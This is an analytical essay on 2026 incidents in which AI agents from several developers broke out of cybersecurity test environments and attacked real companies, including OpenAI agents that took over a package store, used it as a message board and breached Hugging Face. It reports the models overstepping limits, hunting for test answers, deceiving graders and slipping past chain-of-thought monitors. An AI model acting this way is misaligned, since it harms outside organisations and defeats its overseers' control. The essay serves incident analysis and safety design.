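Anthropic switched off its safeguards and Irregular supplied the exercises on the assumption that the test environment was isolated, but neither company had checked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between them. The earliest incident took place in January, but Anthropic only began looking for incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything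 either.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have exposed the problem. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. Somebody who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had only a small chance of seeing one:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

Testing the connection directly would have been much easier, because a program can try to contact an outside address before an exercise starts. The program would have to try from every machine the model could reach. Mythos 5, for example, went online with credentials it found inside the exercise. Anthropic lists live monitoring and careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have helped.

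Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. It has since hardened its test systems and set conditions that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. It also added monitors that halt a run if the model probes the limits of its sandbox (the isolated test system) or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

### Meta, Google and a fictional company that existed

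The same testing company, Irregular, was involved in the Meta and Google cases. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

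Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the companies, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google had known about the hacks since the end of July but felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

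Meta and Google, like Anthropic, had relied on another company to isolate their test environments. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the disclosures refer to one underlying issue in a single exercise, and that it fixed the issue before the first disclosure. But Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios.

The exercise that Irregular describes relied on a second false assumption, that nobody owned the fictional company's name. CTech reports that engineers invented the name for a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data, and that it turned out to match a real internet domain. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had attacked a real website for the same reason.

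Irregular blamed human oversight, but also said that the domain was not widely known and that people can register a matching name after an exercise has been designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that these are different explanations. Irregular proposes to keep rechecking its exercises, but Woodward thinks this directly addresses only the late registration. A designer could instead make the assumption true by using an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register names under it, although this might make it easier for the model to detect that the target is fake.

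### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents in containers with no direct internet access. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI deliberately gave them an internal package store that could fetch material from outside. The isolation therefore depended on the agents being unable to use the store to reach the internet themselves. OpenAI's researchers relied on this isolation whenever they ran an agent without its usual safeguards.

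OpenAI gives the sequence of events in its technical report on the incident:

- **8 May:** An agent in training cannot reach the files its task needs, and tries to get online through the store. It fails.
- **12–13 May:** Agents begin to leave one another notes in the store, which becomes a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents get online through the store. Around this time, an internal team notices some of the notes and some forbidden internet access.
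- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop.
- **4–6 July:** The agents' activity knocks the store offline. Staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it, and block the weaknesses they know about.
- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resume.
- **8–9 July:** Agents get online again through a different weakness, which nobody had known about.
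- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in.

The agents were looking for the answers to their test. No model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Whoever ran the test had left agents working for a long time on problems that may have had no solution, without planning for what the agents might try instead.

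Unlike at Anthropic, several people had seen evidence that the isolation was failing. Staff dealt with each alert as it came, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise what the message board meant. Writing down the assumption that "agents cannot get online or contact one another through the store" might have helped, because the events of May had already disproved it.

OpenAI has removed the store from these environments. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, and is building tools that use its own models to test whether its defences still work. It concludes that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", since later changes can undo them.

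The cryptographer Matthew Green sees the same danger outside test systems. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he replaces the package store with email and shared documents, and the test agents with people's personal assistants. The result has the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. Isolating each agent is therefore not enough if they share a service that can carry messages between them.

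### Misconfiguration, design flaw or misbehaviour

People have offered three diagnoses of these incidents, one of which is misconfiguration. The case for it is strongest in Irregular's exercises, since Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. On this diagnosis, the remedy is to close the connection and check that it is closed. But misconfiguration does not fit the Hugging Face incident well, because the agents got out through a previously unknown vulnerability. It also does not explain why one wrong setting was enough to expose outside companies. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter about Meta's case, calls such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal containment requirements.

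If a single mistake can make a system dangerous, its design is also flawed. Irregular's exercises had no independent block behind the isolation and nothing to detect when a model got online. In the 2024 case, a misconfiguration also opened a barrier, but OpenAI's security did not depend on that barrier. In 2026, OpenAI did have outbound network controls, which stopped one agent's direct attempt to get online, but the agent then got around them through the package store. The remedy is to add barriers that do not share a weak point, enforce them outside the model, and monitor for attempts to cross them.

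The evidence for misbehaviour comes mainly from Anthropic's September assessment. In July the company considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", partly because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's statements.

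Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the systems as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to uploading the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but still took actions outside the sandbox about 45 per cent of the time.

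Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays. Anthropic concludes that the model discounted evidence that its surroundings were real and pursued its task recklessly.

In the models' defence, Anthropic had told them they had no internet access and had not told them which systems they could attack. Many of their training environments were simulations, so they had often been right to assume they were in one. This excuses Opus 4.7 less, because it recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. But Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm.

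A test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, helps to separate the diagnoses because AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI's August disclosure says that AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions. No misconfiguration had let these agents out. The prompt named the networks they could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

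Training can strengthen or weaken this behaviour. OpenAI found that some training tasks rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment when the intended tools did not work. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure, but released a version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

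Evidence for one of these diagnoses doesn't count against the others, because the harm required several failures and avoiding any one of them would have prevented it. Mythos 5 could not have published its package if the connection had been closed or a separate firewall had blocked the upload. It would also have done no harm if it had acted on its observation, early in the run, that publishing to the real store would be a real attack.

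The remedies differ in what they protect. Closing the connection protects one exercise until somebody changes the settings again. Independent barriers protect against future mistakes, but they block internet access that a customer's agent may need. Better training applies wherever the model is used, but it doesn't work reliably. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer Opus 5 still took severely harmful actions in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour.

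### Assumptions that expire as models improve

An assumption about what a model cannot do may be true when designers make it but false a year later. In 2024, o1-preview solved 2.5 per cent of professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, with 12 attempts at each, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. Giving such a model access to a shared package store was a modest risk, because the model was unlikely to find a new vulnerability in the store. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had found several. The repairs of 5 and 6 July seem to have relied on the assumption that the agents would not find another, which held for about two days.

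Anthropic draws a similar lesson about its exercises. A capable agent with a way out of a test system is dangerous even if the system contains only fictional companies and holds no secrets. Such a system can look harmless because nothing inside it is real, but that judgement is fair only for a weak model.

Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, on the assumption that this shows what the model is doing. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In the case of the internal research model, however, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Including the reasoning can therefore make a monitor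 either more or less effective.

Anthropic points out that models do not always write down everything they think, so a monitor that relies on the chain of thought may have nothing to detect.

This matters for OpenAI's fixes, which include much wider monitoring of chains of thought. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is believable for those agents because they reasoned very explicitly, even about attempts to deceive the test's graders. It would be weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a later model that wrote down less of its reasoning.

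A new model can also make some assumptions safer, as with the cinema chain's email assistant. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Designers who record a level of confidence for each assumption, as Loscocco and colleagues recommend, should reassess it for every new model and whenever they give an existing model more time or new tools.
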